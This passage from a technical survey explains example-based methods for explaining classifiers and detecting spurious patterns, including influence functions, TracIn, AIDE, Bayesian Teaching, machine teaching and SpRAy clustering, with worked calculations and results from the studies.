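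A representation is closer than raw inputs to what the model learned, but it differs from the model's decision rule because the last step may ignore some of the information in it. Neither kind of prototype shows which features drive the prediction, so a reader may still focus on the wrong shared feature. Poché and colleagues describe one alternative, which is to look for training examples with similar attributions, so that the model appears to classify them for the same reasons. The choice of examples then depends on the attribution method again.

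### Influence functions

Prototypes don't show which training examples caused the classifier to learn a pattern. Removing one example, retraining, and comparing predictions would measure that example's effect directly, but retraining once for every example is usually far too slow. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) use a technique from statistics to estimate this effect without retraining.

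Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, a measure of how badly the classifier labels it when its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are θ. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples. For a test case t, the estimated rise in loss from removing training example z is

influence of z on t = (1/n) × ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss on one example changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ̂.

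The formula follows from the fact that the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero at θ̂. Removing z takes (1/n)∇L(z, θ̂) out of the average gradient, which is then no longer zero. A small change Δ in the parameters shifts the average gradient by about HΔ, so it returns to zero when HΔ equals the amount removed, which gives Δ = (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying Δ by the gradient for t converts the change in parameters into a change in the test case's loss. Because of H⁻¹, the parameters move further in directions that barely increase the loss on the other training examples.

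For example, suppose a model has one parameter and predicts a single number for the data 0, 1, 2 and 9, with a loss of half the squared error. The best parameter is the mean, 3, and H is 1. The gradient for the point 9 is 3 − 9 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing this point would change the parameter by −6/4, to 1.5. The mean of the other three points is actually 1. The prediction is wrong because the approximation is designed for small changes, and removing one of four points is a large change. With n points, the formula divides the gradient by n, whereas the exact answer divides it by n − 1, so the error in this model would be negligible with thousands of examples.

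The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. Neural networks generally violate the convexity assumption, and their training often stops before reaching a minimum. Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining and found that the two matched closely for a linear model of handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples.

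The sign of z's influence on the loss depends on which label is used to calculate the loss. A positive influence means that z helped the classifier give t that label. If the true label is used and the prediction is wrong, the examples that pushed the classifier towards its mistake have negative influence. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) instead uses the predicted label for text classifiers, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

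#### Four children in a hospital dataset

Koh and Liang planted a spurious pattern to see whether influence would expose it. They used a linear model with 127 features, trained on about 20,000 diabetic patients, to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the 21 children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

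Influence revealed the cause, but inspecting the weights didn't, because 14 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. For a misclassified child chosen at random, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The three who had returned pushed the model towards its error, and the fourth pushed against it. A related calculation, which estimates how changing an input's features would alter the test loss, showed that the "child" feature was an important source of the children's influence.

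This is an unusually clear case of influential examples leading researchers to a spurious pattern. The conditions also favoured the method, because the pattern depended on only four examples and the researchers started from a prediction they knew was wrong. The influence of a word such as "chicago", which appears in hundreds of reviews, would be spread across all of them, so individual reviews might not stand out.

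### Tracing the steps of training

Another way to measure influence is to follow the training process. Many classifiers learn by gradient descent, in which each step changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on a few training examples. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures a training example's influence by how much the test case's loss falls during the steps that used that example. If each step used only one example, the influences of all the training examples would add up exactly to the total fall in the test case's loss over training.

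Calculating the credits exactly would mean replaying the whole training run for each test case. Their method, TracIn, instead uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

TracIn(z, t) = the sum, over checkpoints i, of ηᵢ × ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(t, θᵢ)

Here ηᵢ is the size of the training steps before checkpoint i. The dot product is large and positive when a step that reduces the loss on z would also reduce the loss on t. Garima and colleagues call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

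TracIn doesn't require a Hessian, or training that reaches a minimum of the loss. It also gives credit to each copy of a duplicated example, which an influence function can fail to do. If a training set contains the same fake review twice, removing one copy may change almost nothing, so an influence function can give both a low score even though together they matter.

The checkpoint formula assumes that each example is used once between checkpoints and that the step size stays constant over that interval. The idealised version also assumes that each step uses a single example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because training this way would be far too slow. Garima and colleagues tested part of the approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. The gradient estimate for each step correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss.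 Replacing the full sequence of steps with a few checkpoints lost more information, especially if the checkpoints came from late in training, when gradients are small.

For large models, the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by calculating only its product with particular vectors, but they still need a gradient for every training example. TracIn is simpler to scale, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) shows how to extend it from single examples to whole datasets by adding up the scores. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining AI models, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The tests described above found close agreement in models with a few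 thousand to a few hundred thousand parameters, so they don't establish that the rankings are reliable for current language models. In a large model, it is best to treat the highest-ranked examples as candidates to inspect.

### Outliers and near-duplicates

The training examples with the highest influence scores can be poor ones to show people, even when the scores are accurate. Both methods multiply by the training example's gradient, which tends to be large when the classifier fits the example badly. Mislabelled and ambiguous examples therefore score highly for many test cases. If a classifier sorts photographs into dogs and fish, a photograph containing both may appear in the explanations for many of its predictions.

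In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often influence functions select the same training images for different test images. They found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. These could have included up to 50,000 different images but included only 4,869, and the classifier gave these images' own labels an average probability of only 0.51. Their remedy, RelatIF, divides each influence score by the size of the training example's effect on the whole model, so an example ranks highly only if its effect is specific to the test case. With RelatIF, the number of different images rose to about 26,400 and the average probability to 0.93.

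However, suppressing outliers can hide the examples that matter most. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) compared four methods in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*. With five examples per explanation, RelatIF chose images that were more similar to the test image than those chosen by influence functions (0.76 against 0.52), and two random explanations overlapped less (0.03 against 0.14). But the researchers also planted labelling rules, such as "all French messages are spam", in a set of text messages. The planted rule applied to 80% of the messages chosen by influence functions and 30% of those chosen by RelatIF. RelatIF tended to discard the messages that broke the rule because they had high losses. If the rule is a spurious pattern, those messages are conflict cases.

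TracIn also did poorly in this comparison, although in Garima and colleagues' own experiments it was better than influence functions at finding wrong labels. After they changed 10 per cent of the labels in an image dataset, more than 80 per cent of the wrong ones were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, against less than half for influence functions. The two results are compatible because sensitivity to outliers helps a developer clean the data but produces irrelevant examples for someone who wants to understand one prediction.

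A separate problem is that the chosen examples can be near-duplicates. For one spam message, influence functions returned four training messages that were nearly identical to one another. A reader learned that similar messages had been spam but did not learn what distinguishes spam from other messages.

### AIDE: contrasting examples for different purposes

The same researchers proposed a method that keeps relevant outliers and avoids repetition. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) sorts influential training examples by whether they support or oppose the prediction and by whether they have the predicted label. This gives four groups. If a classifier labels a review "deceptive" because it mentions Chicago, one would expect them to look roughly like this:

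| Group | Effect and label | Likely content |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Supports the prediction, same label | Fake reviews that mention Chicago |
| Support by contrast | Supports the prediction, other label | Genuine reviews that don't mention it |
| Oppose | Opposes the prediction, other label | Genuine reviews that mention Chicago |
| Oppose by contrast | Opposes the prediction, same label | Fake reviews unlike this one |

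Within each group, AIDE first keeps only examples with unusually strong influence. It then searches greedily for a small set that maximises a weighted sum of influence, similarity to the test case and diversity. Similarity, measured in the model's representation, filters out outliers unrelated to the test case but keeps those that resemble it. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the chosen examples, which discourages near-duplicates.

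AIDE chooses which groups to show based on the person's purpose. To explain a correct prediction, it shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous case, it shows "support" and "oppose", so that the person can compare the evidence for each label. For investigating an error, it shows all four groups. This selection can make spurious patterns harder to find. A prediction can be correct for a bad reason, but when it is correct, AIDE leaves out the "oppose" group, which contains the conflict cases.

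In one error that Nematov and colleagues investigated, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a fish "dog". The supporting dog pictures all contained people, and so did the opposing fish pictures, but the contrasting fish pictures didn't. This suggested that the classifier associated people with dogs. The researchers then found other misclassified fish in test pictures that contained people. This is consistent with their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because they didn't remove the people from the pictures to see whether the label changed.

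AIDE did consistently well in the tests with planted rules, but its advantage over plain influence functions varied. For the rule about French messages, 99 per cent of AIDE's supporting examples followed the rule, compared with 93 per cent for influence functions, and 90 per cent of its opposing examples broke it, compared with 91 per cent. The gap was larger for a rule that short messages with a question mark are spam: 88 per cent of AIDE's supporting examples followed it, compared with 52 per cent for influence functions. The weights that balance influence, similarity and diversity were chosen by trial and error, and all the tests used only two classes.

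Nematov and colleagues also showed AIDE's explanations to 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors. All of them agreed that contrast improved their understanding. For the wrong prediction, 88 per cent of the more expert group said the explanation helped them understand it, compared with 67 per cent of the less expert group. To avoid biasing the answers, the researchers did not show the volunteers examples from any other method. The volunteers rated their own understanding and were not asked to predict what the classifier would do next.

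## Choosing examples by what a person is likely to infer from them

Submodular pick, MMD-critic and influence functions rank examples by their relation to the data or to the classifier. They don't explicitly calculate what a reader will conclude, although two people can infer different rules from the same ten reviews. Machine teaching instead uses a mathematical model of a learner and searches for the examples that would lead this simulated learner to a chosen belief.

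### Machine teaching

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a rule that labels numbers between 0 and 1 "yes" if they reach a threshold and "no" otherwise. A student who sees randomly drawn numbers with their labels needs about 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A student who can choose which numbers to ask about needs about ten, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, a "no" just below it and a "yes" just above.

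In general, the teacher looks for the set of examples D that minimises

risk(θ̂) + η × cost(D)

where θ̂ is what the learner concludes from D. The risk measures how far this conclusion is from the target belief. The cost may be the number of examples or the effort of reading them, and η sets how much it counts. To explain a classifier, a designer makes the classifier's own behaviour the target, mistakes included. To train people for the task, the target is the correct labels, and it could also be a sense of when to rely on the classifier.

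The two-example lesson works only if the student already knows that there is a single threshold and places it between the two numbers. Zhu and colleagues show what happens when the teacher is wrong about the student. Suppose a student estimates the slope θ of a line y = θx from one point, using a formula that pulls the estimate towards zero:

θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ)

Suppose the teacher wants to convey a slope of 1 and believes that λ, the strength of the pull, is 1. The teacher can show the point x = 1, y = 2, because a student with λ = 1 would infer a slope of 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If the student's λ is really 2, the student will instead infer a slope of 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

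The teacher in this lesson exaggerated to offset the pull, so the point isn't on the line y = x. Someone explaining a classifier normally has to show real inputs with the classifier's real answers, so they can influence the learner only by choosing which examples to show.

### The Bayesian Teaching rule

Bayesian Teaching expresses the learner's conclusion as a probability. Let x be a case and y the classifier's label for it. Let L(y | S, x) be the probability that the simulated learner gives x the label y after studying the set of examples S. If every candidate set is equally acceptable in advance, the rule is

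P(choose S) = L(y | S, x) / (the sum of L(y | S′, x) over all candidate sets S′)

The probability of choosing a set is therefore proportional to the learner's probability of reaching the classifier's answer. One simple learner measures how well x fits each label's examples, then divides the fit for y by the sum of the two fits.

Suppose a classifier labels a review of a New York hotel "deceptive" because the review mentions Chicago. There are two candidate sets of examples. Set A has two fake reviews that mention Chicago and two genuine ones that don't. Set B has two fake reviews that don't mention Chicago and two genuine ones that do. The fits are invented.

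| Set | Fit to the fake examples | Fit to the genuine examples | Learner's probability of "deceptive" | Probability of choosing the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.36/0.40 = 0.9 | 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.12/0.40 = 0.3 | 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 |

A designer can draw a set at random with these probabilities or choose the most likely one, which is A. In their general account of the method, Yang and colleagues also give each set a prior probability, which can be higher for sets that are simpler or easier to produce. If A had a prior of 1/3 and B had 2/3, the products would be 0.3 and 0.2, and the probabilities of choosing them would be 0.6 and 0.4.

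The genuine reviews in set B are conflict cases. The rule disfavours them because its target is the classifier's answer, which may be false.

### Guessing what an image classifier will answer

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, tested the rule on people. Their classifier was based on ResNet-50, a neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk looked at a photograph and guessed which of two categories a "robot" had chosen for it. They received no feedback. In one trial, the photograph showed a barn, but the network had labeled it "flagpole".

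Participants who received examples saw four training photographs, two from each category. About 10¹¹ sets were possible for each trial, so the researchers searched roughly a million of them and kept one for which a simulated learner assigned the network's answer a probability above 0.8. The simulated learner used the network's representation of the photographs.

Each participant judged 150 photographs, which the researchers had deliberately picked so that the network was wrong about 100 and right about 50. The main comparison was between a group that saw no explanation and one that saw the full explanation, which consisted of the chosen examples and heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the network's answers.

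| Share of the network's answers that people predicted | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Photographs the network got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Photographs the network got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Without an explanation, people mostly expected the network to give the answer they would have given themselves, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. A person who recognised every object and assumed that the network did too would predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors, for a fidelity of 33 per cent in this experiment. Participants who saw no explanation came closer to this pattern than to random guessing. The effect of familiarity with the categories also fit belief projection. The easier seven raters found it to tell a pair of categories apart, the better participants predicted the network's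 correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors.

The full explanation made people expect mistakes more often, both when the network was wrong and when it was right. They still predicted fewer than half of its errors, which is worse than tossing a coin. Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If the percentages in the table held for a classifier that was right 90 per cent of the time, the explanation would lower overall fidelity from about 80 to about 75 per cent. It would make no difference to fidelity for a classifier that was right about 64 per cent of the time. For more accurate classifiers, the explanation is worthwhile only if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

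The main comparison combined examples with heat maps, so it can't show which of them helped. Yang and colleagues compared other groups among their 631 participants to separate the two effects. With heat maps, participants predicted the network's errors better and its correct answers worse, as they did with the full explanation. Showing examples rather than none had no significant effect on either. Helpful examples did lead to better predictions than "random" ones, but only when the network was right. This comparison also favored the helpful examples, because the researchers had spread the "random" sets evenly from very misleading to very helpful, as judged by the simulated learner. The improvement in detecting errors therefore seems to come mainly from the heat maps.

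The simulated learner's probabilities predicted how well people would do on photographs that the network got right, but were unrelated to how well people did on those it got wrong. A likely reason is that the learner shared the network's representation, so after seeing two flagpoles it could treat "flagpole" as a plausible label for a photograph of a barn, while a person who can see the barn is less likely to accept that label. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for spurious patterns, because those patterns cause harm when the classifier is wrong.

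People had some sense of which examples were informative. In a separate study, 74 participants saw two pairs of examples and chose the pair they thought had influenced the network more. They picked the helpful pair over a misleading one 64 per cent of the time and over a truly random one 53 per cent of the time.

Examples seemed to help most when the categories were unfamiliar and the network was right. People who can't tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones have weaker beliefs to project onto a classifier, so examples might help them more than they helped people looking at photographs of barns, though the experiment with photographs can't show whether they would.

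### Keeping outliers out of the teaching set

The best examples for a simulated learner can be strange ones to show a person. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, when they taught people to classify images. They were teaching the correct labels rather than a classifier's answers.

They began with STRICT, an existing method that simulates a learner who always holds one rule from a fixed list. The learner keeps its rule until the rule gives a wrong label, then switches at random to another, favoring rules that fit the labels seen so far. STRICT adds images one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the learner's expected error. In practice, it tended to choose outliers.

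Mac Aodha and colleagues' own method, EXPLAIN, assumes that people learn less from an unusual image. For each image it calculates d, the average squared distance to the other images in its class, and multiplies the weight of the learner's mistaken rules by

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

This factor is 0.5 when d is zero and close to 1 when d is large. A typical image therefore weakens the mistaken rules more than an outlier does, so the method is more likely to select it. Learners see a heat map together with the correct label, and a similar factor favours images with sharp heat maps over those with diffuse ones.

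About 40 people on Mechanical Turk tried each combination of method and topic. They classified 20 images with feedback, then 20 test images without it. The table gives their average accuracy on the test.

| Topic | Random images | Random images with heat maps | STRICT, no heat maps | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Three types of retinal scan | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
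| Three Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Comparing EXPLAIN with random images that also had heat maps isolates the effect of choosing the images. Choosing them added about ten points for retinal scans but only one for butterflies. No group saw STRICT's images with heat maps, or images EXPLAIN chose without its preference for typical ones, so the study can't show how much that preference contributed.

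For the Chinese characters, the chosen images were worse than random ones. The fourth image in the sequence belonged to the same class as the third but looked very different, and the vast majority of learners got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the automatic measures of similarity and of how easy a heat map was to interpret. They had 51 people group the characters by appearance, built a new similarity measure from the groupings, and rated the heat maps by hand. Accuracy with EXPLAIN then rose to 65.4 per cent, the best result for this topic. STRICT, which doesn't use the heat-map ratings, improved only from 51.9 to 53.1 per cent with the new similarity measure. Because EXPLAIN received both changes at once, their separate contributions to its improvement are unknown.

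Before choosing the teaching images, the researchers removed every training image that their best rule misclassified. This step would need to change in a search for spurious patterns, because if the best rule relied on a spurious feature, the step would remove the conflict cases that expose it.

### Adapting the set to what a person knows

A person may learn nothing new from examples that teach someone else a great deal. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates a user's expertise before choosing examples. The program first finds concepts in the classifier's representation, such as colour or shape, from which it can reconstruct the classifier's predictions. The user labels some images, and the program uses the labels to fit an expertise vector, with one number between 0 and 1 for each concept. A simulated user then classifies images as the classifier would, but with each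 concept weighted by its number. The simulated user reasons like the classifier if every number is 1, and ignores colour if the number for colour is 0.

Let g be the simulated user's probability for the classifier's label y. I-CEE selects the training images x, with heat maps e, that have the highest value of

g(y | x) − g(y | x, e)

The aim is to exploit the hypercorrection effect, the finding in educational psychology that people learn more from correcting an error if they were confident in it. The formula doesn't fully match this idea, because it measures how far the heat map lowers the simulated user's confidence in the classifier's label. An image that the user confidently mislabels both with and without the heat map scores zero, even though it seems ideal for hypercorrection.

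Adapting the examples to the user did help in simulations. One simulated user classified objects only by colour and another only by shape. The colour user predicted the classifier's outputs better after training on examples chosen for it than after training on examples chosen for the shape user.

Rong and colleagues then compared I-CEE with Bayesian Teaching in a study of 100 people, half assigned to each method. The images showed either birds or traffic signs. Participants first studied images from four classes presented as if there were only two, so that they would think like a simulated user defined in advance. They then saw 20 explained examples and predicted the classifier's labels for 15 new images. With traffic signs, fidelity was 11.5 per cent higher for I-CEE, a statistically significant difference. With birds, there was no significant difference overall. On the six bird images the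 classifier got wrong, fidelity was 46.3 per cent with I-CEE and 40.3 per cent with Bayesian Teaching.

The study adapted its examples to a state of knowledge that the researchers had created, not to each participant's own knowledge. The result for traffic signs may also have a simpler explanation. Rong and colleagues report that the Bayesian Teaching examples showed the important features of only two of the four classes, so any method that covered all four might have done better.

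### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) added a test of whether a learner improves after studying the examples. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search explores how the game might continue. It differs from a plain classifier because it uses this search and outputs a move rather than a label. The study is still relevant to classifiers because its examples were meant to convey patterns that experts didn't already know, as in the discovering mode.

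The researchers defined a concept as a direction v in the network's internal representation. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several weaker ones. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the network's representations of the positions reached at the same step of a preferred and a weaker line. The researchers looked for a v with few non-zero entries that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

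at every step, so that the preferred line contained at least as much of the concept throughout. For concepts that a plan avoids, they reversed the inequality. Other positions that satisfied the inequalities for the same v served as examples of the concept.

Many directions found this way correspond to familiar ideas or apply to a single position. To filter them, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They kept only concepts for which the student chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the examples, so that it had something to learn. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of a concept's examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since imitating a stronger player might help whatever the positions. In the results they present, the student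 improved much more when trained on the concept's examples, and did better even when tested on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A further filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because they were not easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. Before studying the solutions, the four players together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. Afterwards they found it in 24 of 51. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13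 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The study had no group of grandmasters who learned from random positions, although it made that comparison for the student network. The players may therefore have learned to expect surprising moves from AlphaZero instead of learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for elite players, who routinely look for such moves. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. With only four players, the result can be no more than a proof of concept, which is how the researchers describe it.

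### When the simulated learner differs from real people

In all of these studies, the simulated learner relied on a neural network's representation, usually that of the system being explained. Such a learner may respond to a faint texture that no person would notice, so a set of examples could teach it a spurious pattern perfectly without teaching a person anything. The grandmasters failed to improve on five of 13 concepts, even though all 13 had passed Schut and colleagues' filter. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that an inaccurate learner model leads to unreliable and confusing explanations.

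*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) reports an experiment with 480 people in which students generally learned more from a teacher whose sense of which items were similar resembled their own. A teacher who made no errors but had a similarity match of 0.3 did about as well as one with an error rate of 0.4 and a match of 0.8. People also had expectations that weren't included in the learner model. When each class filled one column of a grid, many participants departed from the model's prediction that they would label new items like their nearest neighbours.

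One can improve the learner model by asking people which items look alike, as Mac Aodha and colleagues did for the Chinese characters, or by updating the model during the lesson. In *Becoming the Expert* (2015), the program shows an image, records the person's guess, revises its model of that person, and then reveals the label. A single set of examples generally can't teach everyone perfectly, so if the same set has to serve many people, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing it for the average student or for the one who would learn least.

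Some researchers replace the simple learner with a trained model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two copies of a classifier's architecture to predict the classifier's answers, one with explanations and one without, and measures the explanations' value by the difference in accuracy. *ConSim* (2025) gives the examples to a large language model and has it predict the answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations, because a capable model can often work out the correct label without them, and that label matches the classifier's answer whenever the classifier is right. The paper therefore balances its samples so that the classifier is wrong on half of them.

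A small pilot with real users needs the same balance of cases the classifier gets right and cases it gets wrong. The designer can have a few people study the chosen examples and predict the classifier's answers to new cases, then compare their predictions with the simulated learner's. If Yang and colleagues had tested only cases the classifier gets right, their simulated learner would have looked like a good model of people.

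## Making sure spurious patterns appear in the chosen set

A set of typical examples can hide a spurious pattern even if the spurious feature appears in every one of them. In most training examples, the spurious feature occurs together with genuine features that indicate the same label, and the classifier is right. A classifier could correctly label a photograph of an otter in a river by recognising either the otter or the water. To tell which, a person needs to see how it labels an otter on land or a different animal in a river.

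A set with no classification errors, like the ten tutorial examples of Lai and colleagues, can arise by chance. Their linear classifier classified 86.3 per cent of new reviews correctly. At that rate, it would classify ten randomly chosen reviews all correctly 23 per cent of the time. The chance was higher for the tutorials because they used training reviews, on which the classifier was more accurate.

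### How many random examples it takes

If a share p of all cases are conflict cases, the probability that n random examples include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2 per cent and n is ten, that probability is 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82, so ten examples include a conflict case only 18 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, 0.98ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which takes 149 examples.

| Share of conflict cases | Chance that ten random examples include one | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
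|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 1,497 |

People may also mistake a single conflict case for a labelling error. If 2 per cent of cases are conflict cases, the set needs 236 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least two.

Showing only the classifier's errors helps if the classifier gets the conflict cases wrong. Suppose conflict cases make up 2 per cent of all cases, and the classifier mislabels 10 per cent of all cases, including every conflict case. One error in five is then a conflict case, and a random sample of ten errors has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one. The person still has to notice how conflict cases differ from errors with other causes.

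A designer who already suspects "chicago" doesn't need to sample, because a text search will find the genuine reviews that contain the word. Spurious features that nobody suspects are harder to find.

### Clustering the explanations

Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a few sensible heat maps don't show that a classifier is sound, because not every image contains the spurious feature. Instead of checking heat maps one at a time, we can compute them for a whole class, group similar ones, and show a person one example from each group.

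Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced a method of this kind, SpRAy, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. SpRAy computes the heat maps by passing the classifier's output backwards through its layers, dividing it at each step according to how much each part contributed. It shrinks the heat maps to a common size and connects similar ones in a graph. In the version Delzer and Bender describe, the connection between heat maps hᵢ and hⱼ can have the strength

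exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the strength falls with distance. Spectral clustering then looks for groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. If the graph consists of k nearly separate groups, a matrix that describes it has k eigenvalues close to zero, followed by a jump. The size and position of the jump therefore suggest how many clusters there are and how distinct they are.

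Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They found that it recognised horses in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two relied on a source tag in the corner of the photograph, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

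Ten random horse photographs would include at least one tagged photograph 89 per cent of the time, so the tag was not hard to find by sampling. People had overlooked it because it seemed irrelevant, and heat maps made it conspicuous. Clustering was more clearly necessary for a second classifier, a neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make photographs square. In aeroplane photographs, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed the pattern when they inspected heat maps from all 20 classes by hand.

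With SpRAy, a person only has to look at a few clusters, but must still work out what the heat maps in each cluster have in common and whether that is a legitimate reason for the label. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes this easier by plotting the results in two dimensions, so that a person can look for separate groups of points.

SpRAy works best when the spurious feature is simple and common. When half of the images of the digit 0 were red and the rest white, Delzer and Bender obtained two clean clusters, one for colour and one for shape. But they found that SpRAy struggled when features were complex or when some combinations of feature and label were very rare. Random sampling also fails when combinations are that rare. Pixel heat maps also can't separate features that occupy the same place, such as a background's texture and its colour. In such cases, Delzer and Bender suggest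 clustering attributions from a deeper layer of the network.

#### Clustering attributions for text

In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) cluster texts by the words that mattered most to the classifier. They represent each text as a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary. The text's five words with the highest attribution scores keep those scores, and all other entries are zero.

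They applied this to 2,500 film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative, dividing them into five clusters. Four clusters had top words such as "terrible" and "boring". The fifth held 5 per cent of the reviews, and its top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". The classifier was using ratings such as "4 / 10". Ratings appeared in 98 per cent of the reviews in this cluster, compared with about 10 per cent of the whole sample. When the researchers clustered the reviews by standard text representations instead, ratings appeared in no more than 16 per cent of the reviews in any cluster they reported.

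The cluster contained only half of the reviews with ratings. Most of the others had at most one digit among their top five words, so the classifier may not have relied on the rating in those. Integrated gradients, a common alternative attribution method, did poorly on this task. A rating is good evidence of a reviewer's opinion, so the pattern is genuine for reviews that include one. However, the pattern inflates estimates of how well the classifier would do on reviews without ratings.

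### Prototypes of the classifier's reasons

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, choose prototypes according to the concepts a network uses. They treat each neuron in a layer as a concept and calculate how much it contributed to each prediction. Every training image of a class then becomes a vector ν of contributions. They model the distribution of these vectors as a mixture of Gaussians, or bell-shaped clouds:

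p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here λ is the weight of a cloud, μ its centre and Σ its shape. Each cloud gives one prototype, which people see as the training image nearest to the cloud's centre. The difference ν − μ shows which concepts a new prediction uses more or less than the prototype does, and a low p(ν) means the prediction is unusual.

Contributions separated the classifier's reasons better than activations did, which measure only how strongly a neuron responds. In one test, the researchers made a prototype for each of eight related animal classes and matched new predictions to these prototypes. Across three networks, the match was right 56 to 71 per cent of the time with contributions and 25 to 42 per cent with activations.

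For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a faint Chinese watermark across the whole picture. A typical example was enough to expose this suspicious feature because the explanation pointed to it. The training images that fitted the prototype badly included a cluster showing cats sitting in cartons, and the network used the cats as evidence for "carton". These images got their own prototype only when the researchers allowed more prototypes. That left more prototypes to inspect, and they varied more when the researchers changed the training sample.

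A person looks at pictures of each prototype's main concepts and recognises, for instance, that one is a watermark. A program can then match new predictions to the prototypes and flag the unusual ones. Dreyer and colleagues warn that estimates of a cloud's shape become unstable when there are few examples, so a rare spurious pattern may not get a reliable prototype.

### Ranking each class by a spurious feature

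Clusters show that a classifier uses a feature, but they may not show how it classifies images without that feature. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) sorts the images of a class by how strongly spurious features are present, so that people can compare the two ends. In the ranking for "otter", otters in water are at one end and otters on land are at the other.

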